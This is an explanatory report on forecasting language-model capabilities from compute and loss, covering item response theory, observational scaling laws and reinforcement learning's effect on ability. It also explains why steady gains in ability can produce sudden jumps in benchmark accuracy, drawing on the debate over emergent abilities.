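Developers often train small models on several text mixtures to choose one for a large model. Truong and colleagues tested whether their method could help developers choose. The researchers estimated the difficulty and slope of every question from five randomly chosen mixtures. For the other 20 mixtures, they gave each checkpoint only 50 questions per benchmark, or 500 out of 37,682. A program chose the most informative question each time, given the answers so far. The researchers then fitted the trend on smaller models and predicted,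 for each pair of mixtures, which would give the better 1-billion-parameter model.

Their preferred version used the probability that the model gave to the right option, which provides more information per question than marking answers right or wrong. In a simulation of the one-parameter model, two test-takers were enough to recover the question difficulties almost perfectly with this method, while right-or-wrong answers needed at least 64 for similar accuracy. But the simulation favoured the method, because it added very little noise to the probabilities and generated them from the same formula that the researchers then fitted.

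On real models, the method did about as well on ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and MMLU as a conventional scaling law that also used probabilities. It did better than all the alternatives on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, but yielded no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

Truong and colleagues attribute these failures to questions that are too alike. The difficulties on BoolQ had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge. But similar difficulty alone can't explain the failures, because Benchmark A in the previous section had identical items and measured ability very precisely near their difficulty. For BoolQ to be uninformative, its questions must also be far too easy or far too hard for the models, or have shallow slopes.

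The estimated abilities predicted accuracy on harder questions. The researchers split each benchmark into an easy and a hard half, estimated ability from the easy half alone, and used it to predict accuracy on the hard half at each level of compute. The average error was low. Abilities estimated on ARC Easy also predicted the trend on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions. This is evidence that one ability can explain results on tests of the same kind.

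It is less clear whether the straight line continues to frontier models. The largest model in the study had about one seventieth of Chinchilla's parameters, and the study reports the line as an observation, without a theory to explain it. The method also needs earlier models' answers to estimate how hard the questions are, so it can't forecast results on a new benchmark.

#### Differences between model families

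Models from different developers don't all lie on the same line relating compute to ability. Ruan and colleagues (2024) studied this with what they called observational scaling laws. They collected benchmark results for existing models, which avoided the cost of training a series of new ones. From these results they extracted a few underlying capabilities and estimated how they rise with compute within each model family, such as Llama or Qwen.

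Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, criticise this approach for using a separate coefficient for every pair of family and benchmark. They say this makes the model hard to interpret and its predictions weak. Their own formula is simpler:

ability = family efficiency + effect of model size and training data

Size and data have the same effect in every family, but more efficient families start from a higher level. If tenfold compute adds one unit of ability and one family's efficiency is half a unit higher than another's, the less efficient family needs 3.2 times as much compute to reach the same ability. The formula allows several abilities, each with its own family efficiency and response to size and data.

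Cai and colleagues applied it to hundreds of models on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They concluded that skill-specific patterns, which vary between model families and benchmarks, describe the results better than one overall law. A forecaster who knows only a model's compute can therefore make a large error, even if ability rises in a straight line within each family.

### Predicting accuracy from loss

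An older approach keeps loss in the chain. Bhagia and colleagues (2024) first predicted loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Truong and colleagues describe the method with two formulas. The first is the power law. The second is an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = h·σ(s·(L − L₀)) + g

L is the loss on the benchmark's own questions, which is more relevant to accuracy than loss on general text. L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and s is a negative number that sets how steeply accuracy rises as loss falls. The curve starts at g, which can represent guessing, and h is its total height. Truong and colleagues note that the fit is sensitive to the starting values and settings the analyst chooses.

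The two-step method and the straight line in log compute can fit the same past results but give different predictions for future models. Suppose two models trained with 10²¹ and 10²² operations score 27% and 50% on a benchmark whose items are equally difficult and can't be guessed. One forecaster assumes that the log-odds of success rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Another assumes that they rise linearly as loss falls, and calculates loss using the Chinchilla constants.

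| Compute | Forecast from log compute | Forecast from loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 27% | 27% |
| 10²² | 50% | 50% |
| 10²³ | 73% | 67% |
| 10²⁴ | 88% | 77% |
| 10²⁶ | 98% | 86% |

The forecast from loss never goes above 91%, because loss can't fall below its floor, while the forecast from log compute approaches 100%. A real two-step forecast would have different numbers, since it uses the benchmark's own loss, but it would also level off when loss does. Results from small models may not show which forecast is right.

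#### How often the trends fail

Researchers call benchmarks "downstream tasks" to distinguish them from loss. In *Scaling laws are unreliable for downstream tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data and found that performance on these tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

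This seems to conflict with the results of Truong and colleagues, whose method produced useful trends on seven of ten benchmarks. But they tested whether a trend could rank training mixtures correctly, which it can do even when it predicts the scores badly. In both studies, some benchmarks had no usable trend. Forecasters should therefore check that scores on a benchmark have scaled smoothly across existing models before extending the curve to larger ones.

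#### The probability of wrong options

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found a reason why accuracy on multiple-choice tests is harder to predict than loss. A model's answer is usually the option it gives the highest probability, so whether it is correct depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Loss on the right answer doesn't measure how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

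For example, a small model might give the right option a probability of 20% and the three wrong options 10%, 5% and 5%. (The other 60% goes to text that isn't among the options.) The model answers correctly, and its loss on the right answer is 1.61. A larger model might give the right option 30% and the wrong ones 35%, 3% and 2%. Its loss is only 1.20, but it answers incorrectly. This could happen if the larger model has learned what a plausible answer looks like but not yet how to reject one that is plausible but wrong.

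Schaeffer and colleagues traced the calculation from loss to accuracy in stages. The first stage converts the right option's log probability into a probability. The next divides that by the total probability of all the options. In the example, this share falls from 50% for the small model to 43% for the larger one. The last stage records only whether the right option had the highest probability. The relationship with compute weakened over these stages, mainly because of the comparison with specific wrong options. To forecast accuracy, a researcher also has to predict how the probabilities of those wrong options will change with scale.

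Truong and colleagues used the share calculated in the middle stage to estimate ability. This share takes the wrong options into account, and it can improve before the model's answer changes from wrong to right.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The published loss figures are for models straight after pretraining. Developers then train them further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is how reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 learn to work through a problem at length before answering.

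Reinforcement learning can raise a model's ability without changing its loss. Replying to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledges that longer reasoning doesn't lower loss either.

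Kaplan's post compares several OpenAI models on loss and on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives the values. The table lists both the AECI values and Epoch AI's published ECI values for the same models. It also shows the expected accuracy that each value implies on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's parameters from the previous section (difficulty 145.4, slope 0.21).

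| Model | Loss | AECI | ECI | Expected accuracy from AECI | Expected accuracy from ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 | 2% | 3% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 | 35% | 36% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 | 15% | 16% |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their AECI values are 127 and 149. If AECI points were the same as ECI points, GPT-4o's expected accuracy on this benchmark would be σ(0.21 × (127 − 145.4)), or about 2%. For o3 it would be σ(0.21 × (149 − 145.4)), or about 68%. The 22-point gap would make o3's odds of success about 100 times as high as GPT-4o's.

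However, the two scales differ. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference note written outside that organisation, few results connect the internal and public data, so scores on the two scales are not directly comparable. The ECI column is therefore safer to use for the calculation. It gives 3% for GPT-4o and 59% for o3, and the conclusion is the same. These percentages are still approximate because Epoch AI's estimates change over time.

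GPT-4.5 provides a stronger test because it had the lowest loss of the four models. Its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, which is more than a year's progress at the pace of 2022 to 2025. Yet it ranked third in ability, behind o1 and o3. The 90% intervals for ECI don't overlap between GPT-4.5 (134.9 to 139.4) and o1 (140.9 to 143.7), so the difference between them is probably not due to measurement error.

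Anthropic's models show the same pattern. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses but AECI values of 130, 133 and 140. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart, but Epoch AI puts them at 126.2 and 153.3 on the ECI. On the same benchmark, their expected accuracy would be about 2% and 84%.

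Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. The figures can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra computation reasoning models use while answering, or from other changes developers may have made to later training. They do show that loss after pretraining can stay almost constant while ability rises a great deal.

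Pretraining still seems to matter. Pachocki argues that most other methods only make use of the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and later training as a way to give the model access to it. On this view, a better pretrained model has more knowledge and intelligence for reinforcement learning to draw on. Loss could then remain a good guide to what a developer can achieve with a fixed method of later training, even though it is a poor guide when that method changes.

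#### Changes of pace at different times

Loss and ability also began to improve faster at different times. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year among models without extended reasoning, and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster only in February 2026, about a year and a half later.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread by the writer nostalgebraist, examines each company's ECI scores separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Some observers attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. Both explanations predict a faster rise, so the scores alone can't show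 which is right.

The recent acceleration in loss has not produced a comparable jump on the ECI so far. The highest score rose from 156.2 in February 2026 to 162.5 in June, a rate of about 18 points a year, compared with 14 earlier. Each score has an uncertainty of about 3 points, so even this small acceleration is doubtful. The comparison with loss is also imperfect, because the loss figures cover only OpenAI, while the June record is from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

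#### Loss as a safety limit

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This would work only if a given loss roughly indicated what a model can do. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and Du and colleagues have reported loss thresholds for particular abilities. But according to Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

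Companies also can't compare their loss figures directly. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A developer can also change its loss figure without an equivalent change in ability by altering the training process or the format of the test text.

Kaplan also objects that limiting pretraining alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic instead favours a combination of measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

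## How steady ability gains produce a sudden rise in accuracy

AI models can gain the same amount of ability with every release and still go from failing most of a benchmark to passing most of it within a few releases. Five features of tests can cause this: questions of similar difficulty, all-or-nothing marking of long answers, counting only a model's top choice, guessing, and small samples. Each affects the data differently, so an analyst who has more than the headline scores can often tell which one caused the rise.

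### Steep benchmark curves

A benchmark curve is steep when its items are steep and have similar difficulties, as on benchmark A in the five-model example. How quickly accuracy climbs over time also depends on how quickly ability grows. If a benchmark has slope α and models gain g units of ability a year, the climb from accuracy p₁ to p₂ takes

years = [log-odds of p₂ − log-odds of p₁] / (α·g)

Going from 20% to 80% accuracy raises the log-odds by 2.77. The table applies the formula to the slopes that Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI (0.21) and WeirdML (0.08). It uses the rates of progress for models with extended reasoning (14 ECI points a year) and without it (6 points a year).

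| Going from 20% to 80% | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points needed | 13 | 35 |
| Time at 14 points a year | 11 months | 2.5 years |
| Time at 6 points a year | 2.2 years | 5.8 years |

The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, so models should reach 50% on both at the same time. If ability grows by 14 points a year, then over the twelve months centered on that date, accuracy would rise from 19% to 81% on ARC-AGI but only from 36% to 64% on WeirdML.

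If a steep benchmark curve causes the sudden rise in accuracy, the log-odds of accuracy should increase linearly with ability, even during the apparent jump. We can test this by comparing the ARC-AGI-2 scores from the start of this report with the ECI values that Epoch AI publishes for the same models.

| Model | ECI | ARC-AGI-2 | Log-odds | Log-odds gained per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 17.6% | −1.54 | |
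| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 52.9% | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 73.3% | 1.01 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 85.0% | 1.73 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 92.5% | 2.51 | 0.33 |

Accuracy rose 35 points in the first step and 7.5 in the last, but the values in the last column vary much less. The high first value in that column may be measurement error. The published intervals allow a true gap of 5 ECI points between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which would lower the value to 0.33. A steep curve and fairly steady gains in ability can therefore explain most of this eight-month rise. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI estimates the ECI from benchmark scores.

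Sometimes ability itself jumps. According to Epoch AI, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 6% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released ten weeks later, scored 77%. The two models are about 11 ECI points apart, which is nearly ten months of progress at the recent pace. A jump in ability should raise scores on many benchmarks at once, unlike a steep curve, which affects only its own benchmark.

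### All-or-nothing scoring of many steps

One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, and one wrong line can make a program fail. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

success rate on the whole task = pⁿ

| Success per step | All 10 steps | All 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | about 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 11% | about 0 | 3 |
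| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025). A model with accuracy p on each step completes a task of n steps with success rate s when n = ln s / ln p. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest task the model can complete half the time about ten times as long.

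*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) connects the same formula to loss. If each step is one token, p is e^(−loss), so accuracy on an n-token answer is e^(−n × loss). As loss falls smoothly, accuracy can therefore stay near zero and then rise sharply.

Plotted against ability, the effect looks a little different. Suppose each step follows Rasch's formula:

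| Ability minus step difficulty | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| All ten steps | 0.1% | 4% | 28% | 62% | 83% | 94% |

Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 2.8 units of ability on a single step and 2.0 on the ten-step task. Adding more steps hardly narrows this range further, and mostly delays the rise and lowers the success rates before it. The ten-step task reaches 50% accuracy at an ability of 2.6. On a single question that reached 50% at the same ability, the weakest model in the table would have a 7% chance of success, compared with 0.1% on the ten-step task. A chart of accuracy on the ten-step task would therefore stay near zero during much of the early progress.

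Two patterns in the data point to this mechanism: success falls by a constant factor with each added step, and scores for individual steps improve smoothly while the score for the whole task rises suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives a well-known example in which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. If an answer consists of three independent digits, these scores imply success rates of about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. The log-odds of getting a digit right then rise by 0.9 per doubling of model size between the first two models and by 0.8 between the last two. For the whole answer, they rise by 1.9 and 1.0, so the digit scores are much closer to a steady trend. This is only a rough check, because there are just three models, some sums have four digits, and digits that involve carrying are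 harder.

#### Correlated steps and repaired errors

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that tokens are not independent. The table shows how much dependence can matter for a ten-step task with an average success rate of 90% per step before any repair.

| Pattern of errors | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 35% |
| Half the attempts flawless, the rest at 80% per step | 55% |
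| Independent errors, half of them repaired | 60% |
| All steps succeed or fail together | 90% |

When errors cluster in the same attempts, more attempts have no errors. In the extreme case, where each attempt gets either every step right or every step wrong, the whole task is no harder than one step, and requiring several correct steps no longer makes accuracy rise suddenly.

If a model gets each step right on the first attempt with probability p and repairs a share r of its errors, its effective success rate per step is p + (1 − p)r. Repair makes long tasks easier, but it can also make the rise in accuracy more sudden if models learn to repair errors while their first attempts are improving. If first-attempt success per step rises from 80% to 90%, the chance of getting all ten steps of a task right rises from 11% to 35% without repair, or to 60% if the better model also repairs half its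 errors.

Repair can also work on whole tasks. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes an agent, built on the model Qwen3.8-27B, that tries to fix its failed tasks. Its score on GAIA, a test of practical assistant tasks, rose from 59.4% to 75.8%, so it recovered about 40% of its failures. Comparing this score with an older model's first attempts would overestimate the improvement in the underlying model.

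A model's success rate per step can also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success on the whole task within 15 turns. At a constant 99% success rate per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

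To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the record contained no errors, which makes long tasks harder than pⁿ suggests. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. This further drop can't lower an all-or-nothing score, because the first error has already failed the task, but it makes recovery less likely. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this further drop.

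### Taking only the top answer

Multiple-choice tests usually count only a model's most probable option, so when two options are nearly tied, a very small change in their probabilities changes the score from 0 to 1.

This produces a jump on a whole benchmark only if many questions reach the tie at about the same time. Suppose a benchmark has two-option questions, and a model's average log-odds for the right option rise by 0.2 with each release. The log-odds for individual questions follow a bell curve around that average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 if the questions are alike and 1 if they are varied.

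| Typical probability of the right option | Accuracy, similar questions | Accuracy, varied questions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 34% |
| 45% | 16% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 84% | 58% |
| 60% | 98% | 66% |

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale and the benchmark records only whether that score has passed a threshold.

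An analyst can recognise this mechanism if the probability the model gives the right option rises smoothly through the jump. Before the jump, the right option is often a close second. If the model picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, the jump disappears, and accuracy on the similar questions rises only from about 40% to 60%.

When a question has more than two options, whether the model's answer flips also depends on how probability shifts among the wrong ones. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) suggests that researchers may be able to find scaling laws for the probabilities of wrong options too, which would make flips easier to predict.

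### A guessing floor

If a model can solve a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate c (about 25% with four options), then

expected score = c + (1 − c)k

Guessing makes early gains smaller and noisier. The table shows roughly how many four-option questions are needed for a model's expected score to be two standard errors above chance. The last column shows how many open-ended questions, where guessing never helps, the same model needs for a 95% chance of getting at least one right.

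| Questions the model can solve | Expected score with four options | Four-option questions needed | Open-ended questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.8% | 13,000 | 300 |
| 5% | 28.8% | 530 | 60 |
| 10% | 32.5% | 130 | 30 |
| 20% | 40.0% | 33 | 14 |

On a test of 200 four-option questions, a model that can solve 5% of the questions and guesses on the rest has about a one-in-five chance of scoring lower than a model that guesses on all of them. Several releases can therefore improve while their scores stay around 25%.

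A plateau at chance level rather than zero suggests this mechanism. On a four-option test, the log-odds of the raw score stay near −1.1 before they start to climb. All-or-nothing scoring produces the opposite pattern, with log-odds rising fastest when scores are lowest. An analyst can remove the floor by asking the questions without listing the options, or by converting the score to (score − c)/(1 − c), where c is the chance score. The conversion does not remove the noise.

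Developers try to avoid tests on which their small models show no progress. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes using a series of smaller models to find mathematics benchmarks and metrics that give a useful signal at small scale.

### Too few questions or attempts

A test of 100 questions, with one attempt at each, can't record a score between 0% and 1%. If a model has the same success rate p on every question, its chance of getting all n wrong is

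(1 − p)ⁿ

In the next table, each release triples the odds of success, so the log-odds rise by the same amount every time.

| Release | True success rate | Chance of scoring zero on 20 questions | Chance of scoring zero on 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 98% | 82% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 94% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 84% | 17% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 21% | about 0 |
| 6 | 19.6% | 1% | about 0 |
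| 7 | 42.2% | about 0 | about 0 |

On the 20-question test, the first four releases will each probably score zero, and the seventh will get about eight questions right. On a chart of these results, the ability would seem to appear around the fifth release, although the odds of success grew at the same rate throughout.

Testing a model on more questions, or more times on the same ones, shows whether a score of zero reflects a small success rate, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found for arithmetic in the GPT-3 family. Repeating the same questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it shows only how the model does on those questions. If the test has just 20 questions, adding new ones gives more information about the wider task.

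All-or-nothing scoring often makes success rates so low that a short test misses them. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time has a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 ten-step tasks.

Testing too few models can also make a rise look abrupt. In the addition example, the largest model was 13 times the size of the middle one, which was only about twice the size of the smallest. Models of 30 and 70 billion parameters might have scored between 8% and 80%.

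### When larger models do worse on some questions

All five mechanisms can produce a sudden rise even if models never get worse at any question as their ability grows. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) found another way a sudden rise can happen, in which performance on some questions gets worse before it gets better.

The researchers tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks known for sudden rises in accuracy. One was MMLU, and the other five, including arithmetic and questions in Persian, came from a collection of tests called BIG-bench. For each question, they added up the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, calculated the right option's share of that total, q, and scored the answer as −(1 − q)². A model that is certain of the right answer scores 0, and one that spreads its probability evenly over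 four options scores −0.56. Unlike accuracy, this score can change while the model's top answer stays the same.

Wu and Lo grouped the questions by difficulty, based on how well models did on them below the level of compute at which overall accuracy took off. As compute grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. These opposing trends roughly cancelled out at first, which kept overall accuracy flat. It took off at about the point where performance on the easiest questions began its second rise, because both groups were then improving.

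An invented example with two equal groups shows the arithmetic:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 45% | 55% | 48% | 65% | 80% |
| Hard questions | 20% | 10% | 17% | 25% | 40% |
| Average | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45% | 60% |

Individual questions show similar swings. One easy question asks which of four products comes from cacao seeds. Three models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters, all trained on the same text, assigned probabilities of 37%, 71% and 32% to "chocolate". A hard question asks what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface. The same models assigned probabilities of 11%, 2% and 18% to the right answer, "none of these".

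For the hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn a simpler task that leads them to a wrong answer. One MMLU question asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat *doesn't* flow without external energy. Smaller models gave an average of 29% to "hot to cold", which would be right without the "doesn't", and 18% to the correct "cold to hot". A model that knows some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse than one that guesses. For the easy questions, they suggest double descent, a pattern in which error falls as networks grow, rises as they fit noise in the training data, and falls again as they grow further. Wu and Lo did not test either explanation directly.

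#### Why this breaks the usual assumption

The standard formulas of item response theory give every question a positive slope, so every response curve rises with ability, and so does the benchmark curve. If that assumption holds, a flat benchmark score means that accuracy isn't improving much on any question. But if some response curves fall, the score can stay flat because large gains on some questions cancel out large losses on others.

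Falling curves also distort estimates. Over the part of the range where accuracy falls as ability rises, a right answer is evidence of lower ability. An analyst who fits an S-shaped curve to smaller models' results on a hard question may get one that slopes downwards, and so predict that larger models will fail.

Allowing for more than one ability may solve the problem. In the heat question, knowing physics makes the tempting wrong answer more likely, while understanding negation makes the right answer more likely. If models improve at physics first and at negation later, their chance of answering correctly can fall and then rise even though neither ability declines.

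#### How strong the evidence is

The pattern depends on the measure. When Wu and Lo used plain accuracy, scores on the hardest groups of questions fell to near zero, below the level of guessing, and did not clearly recover. When they used the right option's raw probability instead of its share of the total probability of the listed options, the falls disappeared on arithmetic and the Persian questions. On three tasks without a sudden rise, most groups improved with scale.

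The sorting method may also exaggerate the pattern, because Wu and Lo defined difficulty using the same small models whose results they then plotted. Suppose these models mostly guess, and the mid-sized ones tend to make the same guesses. Questions will then tend to be sorted as easy if the shared guess is right and hard if it is wrong. As a result, accuracy at middling sizes will show a hump on the easy questions and a dip on the hard ones. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the results of another would test this.

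Wu and Lo also tried to predict the sudden rise in accuracy from the smaller models alone, by fitting separate curves to easy and hard questions and averaging them. This method predicted the rise on MMLU, which a single S-shaped curve missed. But they chose the type of curve for each group after seeing the patterns, and more flexible curves gave poor predictions. The result is better evidence for looking at easy and hard questions separately than for this forecasting method.

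Other studies suggest that falling curves are a minority. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) reports that success on most tasks rises steadily with model size. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) examined 19,890 cases, each pairing one question with one series of models that process images and text. In 31% of the cases, average accuracy was below 20%. For this hardest group, the researchers compared the quarter of models with the least compute to the quarter with the most. The probability of the right option rose by more than 5 percentage points in 32% of these cases and fell by more than 5 points in 28%. The rises and falls largely offset each other, so the average gain was only 1.4 points.

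## Are sudden jumps only artefacts of measurement?

Tests can make steady progress look sudden, but models may also gain some abilities suddenly. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, and van Duijn and colleagues still describe the suddenness as contested in their 2026 textbook. The best-known jumps, in arithmetic, came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. In experiments on small models, researchers have since found other abrupt changes that remain under smoother scoring.

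### Three meanings of emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if scores stay near random guessing up to some scale and then rise well above it in a way that the trend from smaller models would not have predicted.

People use "sudden jump" for three different things. A rise can be steep, meaning that models go from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding over a small increase in scale. It can be unpredicted, meaning that smaller models' results showed no sign of it. Or it can come from a change inside the model, such as a new way of computing the answer.

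A steep rise in scores, an unpredictable rise and an abrupt change inside the model can each occur without the others. On benchmark A in the five-model example, accuracy rises from 12% to 88% over two units of ability, but anyone who knows the items' slope and difficulty can predict this. Abrupt internal changes may also produce no steep rise in the average score. If a model family acquires hundreds of skills, each abruptly but at a different model size, its average score rises gradually.

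In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell examine the debate from the viewpoint of complexity science and reserve the word "emergence" for changes inside the model. They require researchers to identify a compact mechanism that predicts the model's behaviour without reference to its individual parameters, as quoted in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. By this standard, an accuracy curve can't show whether an ability is emergent, however steep it is. Other researchers, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes, call an ability emergent simply because developers didn't explicitly train the model for it, a usage that doesn't depend on how suddenly the ability appears.

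### The jumps reported in 2022

The BIG-bench project, in which 450 researchers contributed 204 tasks, introduced a numerical measure of suddenness called breakthroughness, and a companion measure called linearity. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formulas:

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared step)

linearity = (highest score − lowest score) / √(mean squared step)

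A step is the difference in score between one model and the next larger one. One large step among many small ones raises the mean squared step but hardly affects the median, so breakthroughness is high and linearity is low. Both measures are negative if the highest-scoring model is smaller than the lowest-scoring one.

| Scores of four models, smallest first | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
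| 5%, 33%, 62%, 90% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 90% | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| 25.0%, 25.1%, 25.2%, 27.0% | 20 | 1.9 |

The last row has the highest breakthroughness, although its total gain is only two points and could be noise. When most models score about the same, the median step is close to zero, which makes the ratio very large. A high value is therefore a reason to look at a task more closely, but only weak evidence of a jump. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by a BIG-bench contributor, tasks that depend on knowledge improved gradually, while breakthroughs occurred on tasks with several steps or brittle scoring.

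Wei and colleagues judged the curves for 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They listed 58 tasks on which scores rose smoothly, 67 on which scores stayed near chance and then rose, and 45 on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups. Wei and colleagues suggested that abilities might later emerge on the 45 flat tasks. One of these was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. GPT-6 Astra scores 95% on its harder successor.

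Their best example of an unpredicted rise was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that a different network design might be needed. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, later beat chance without that change.

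The evidence for steepness was weaker, because the model families had large gaps between sizes. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Gopher and Chinchilla scored about 25% on MMLU, which is chance, and the largest versions scored far higher. But the largest Gopher used 43 times as much training compute as the 7-billion-parameter version, and the largest Chinchilla used 66 times as much. Neither family had a model in between, so scores might have climbed gradually between those sizes.

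Size alone didn't determine when abilities appeared. Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and Google's largest LaMDA model did no better than chance, even though those two models had more parameters and used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in network design as possible reasons.

### The argument that the jumps are a mirage

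In their 2023 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these jumps came from researchers' choice of metric. Their argument has three premises: that performance per token improves smoothly with scale, that researchers reported jumps mainly under a few harsh metrics, and that a gentler metric or a larger test makes the jumps disappear. They tested it on arithmetic, BIG-bench and image models.

For arithmetic, the researchers used the four GPT-3 models then publicly available, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose suddenly with model size. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this metric, the models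 improved smoothly with size.

They also added questions to the test. On the larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as the formula for multi-step tasks predicts. This result matters more than the edit distance one because accuracy itself improved steadily once the test could detect low success rates.

The researchers checked which BIG-bench metrics produced jumps and found that at most five of 39 gave any high breakthroughness scores. In Wei and colleagues' hand-labelled data, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under either exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, or multiple choice grade, which counts only the top option. Some apparent jumps could also be due to chance. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make 88,000 combinations, so a few curves will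 look sudden even if nothing unusual happened.

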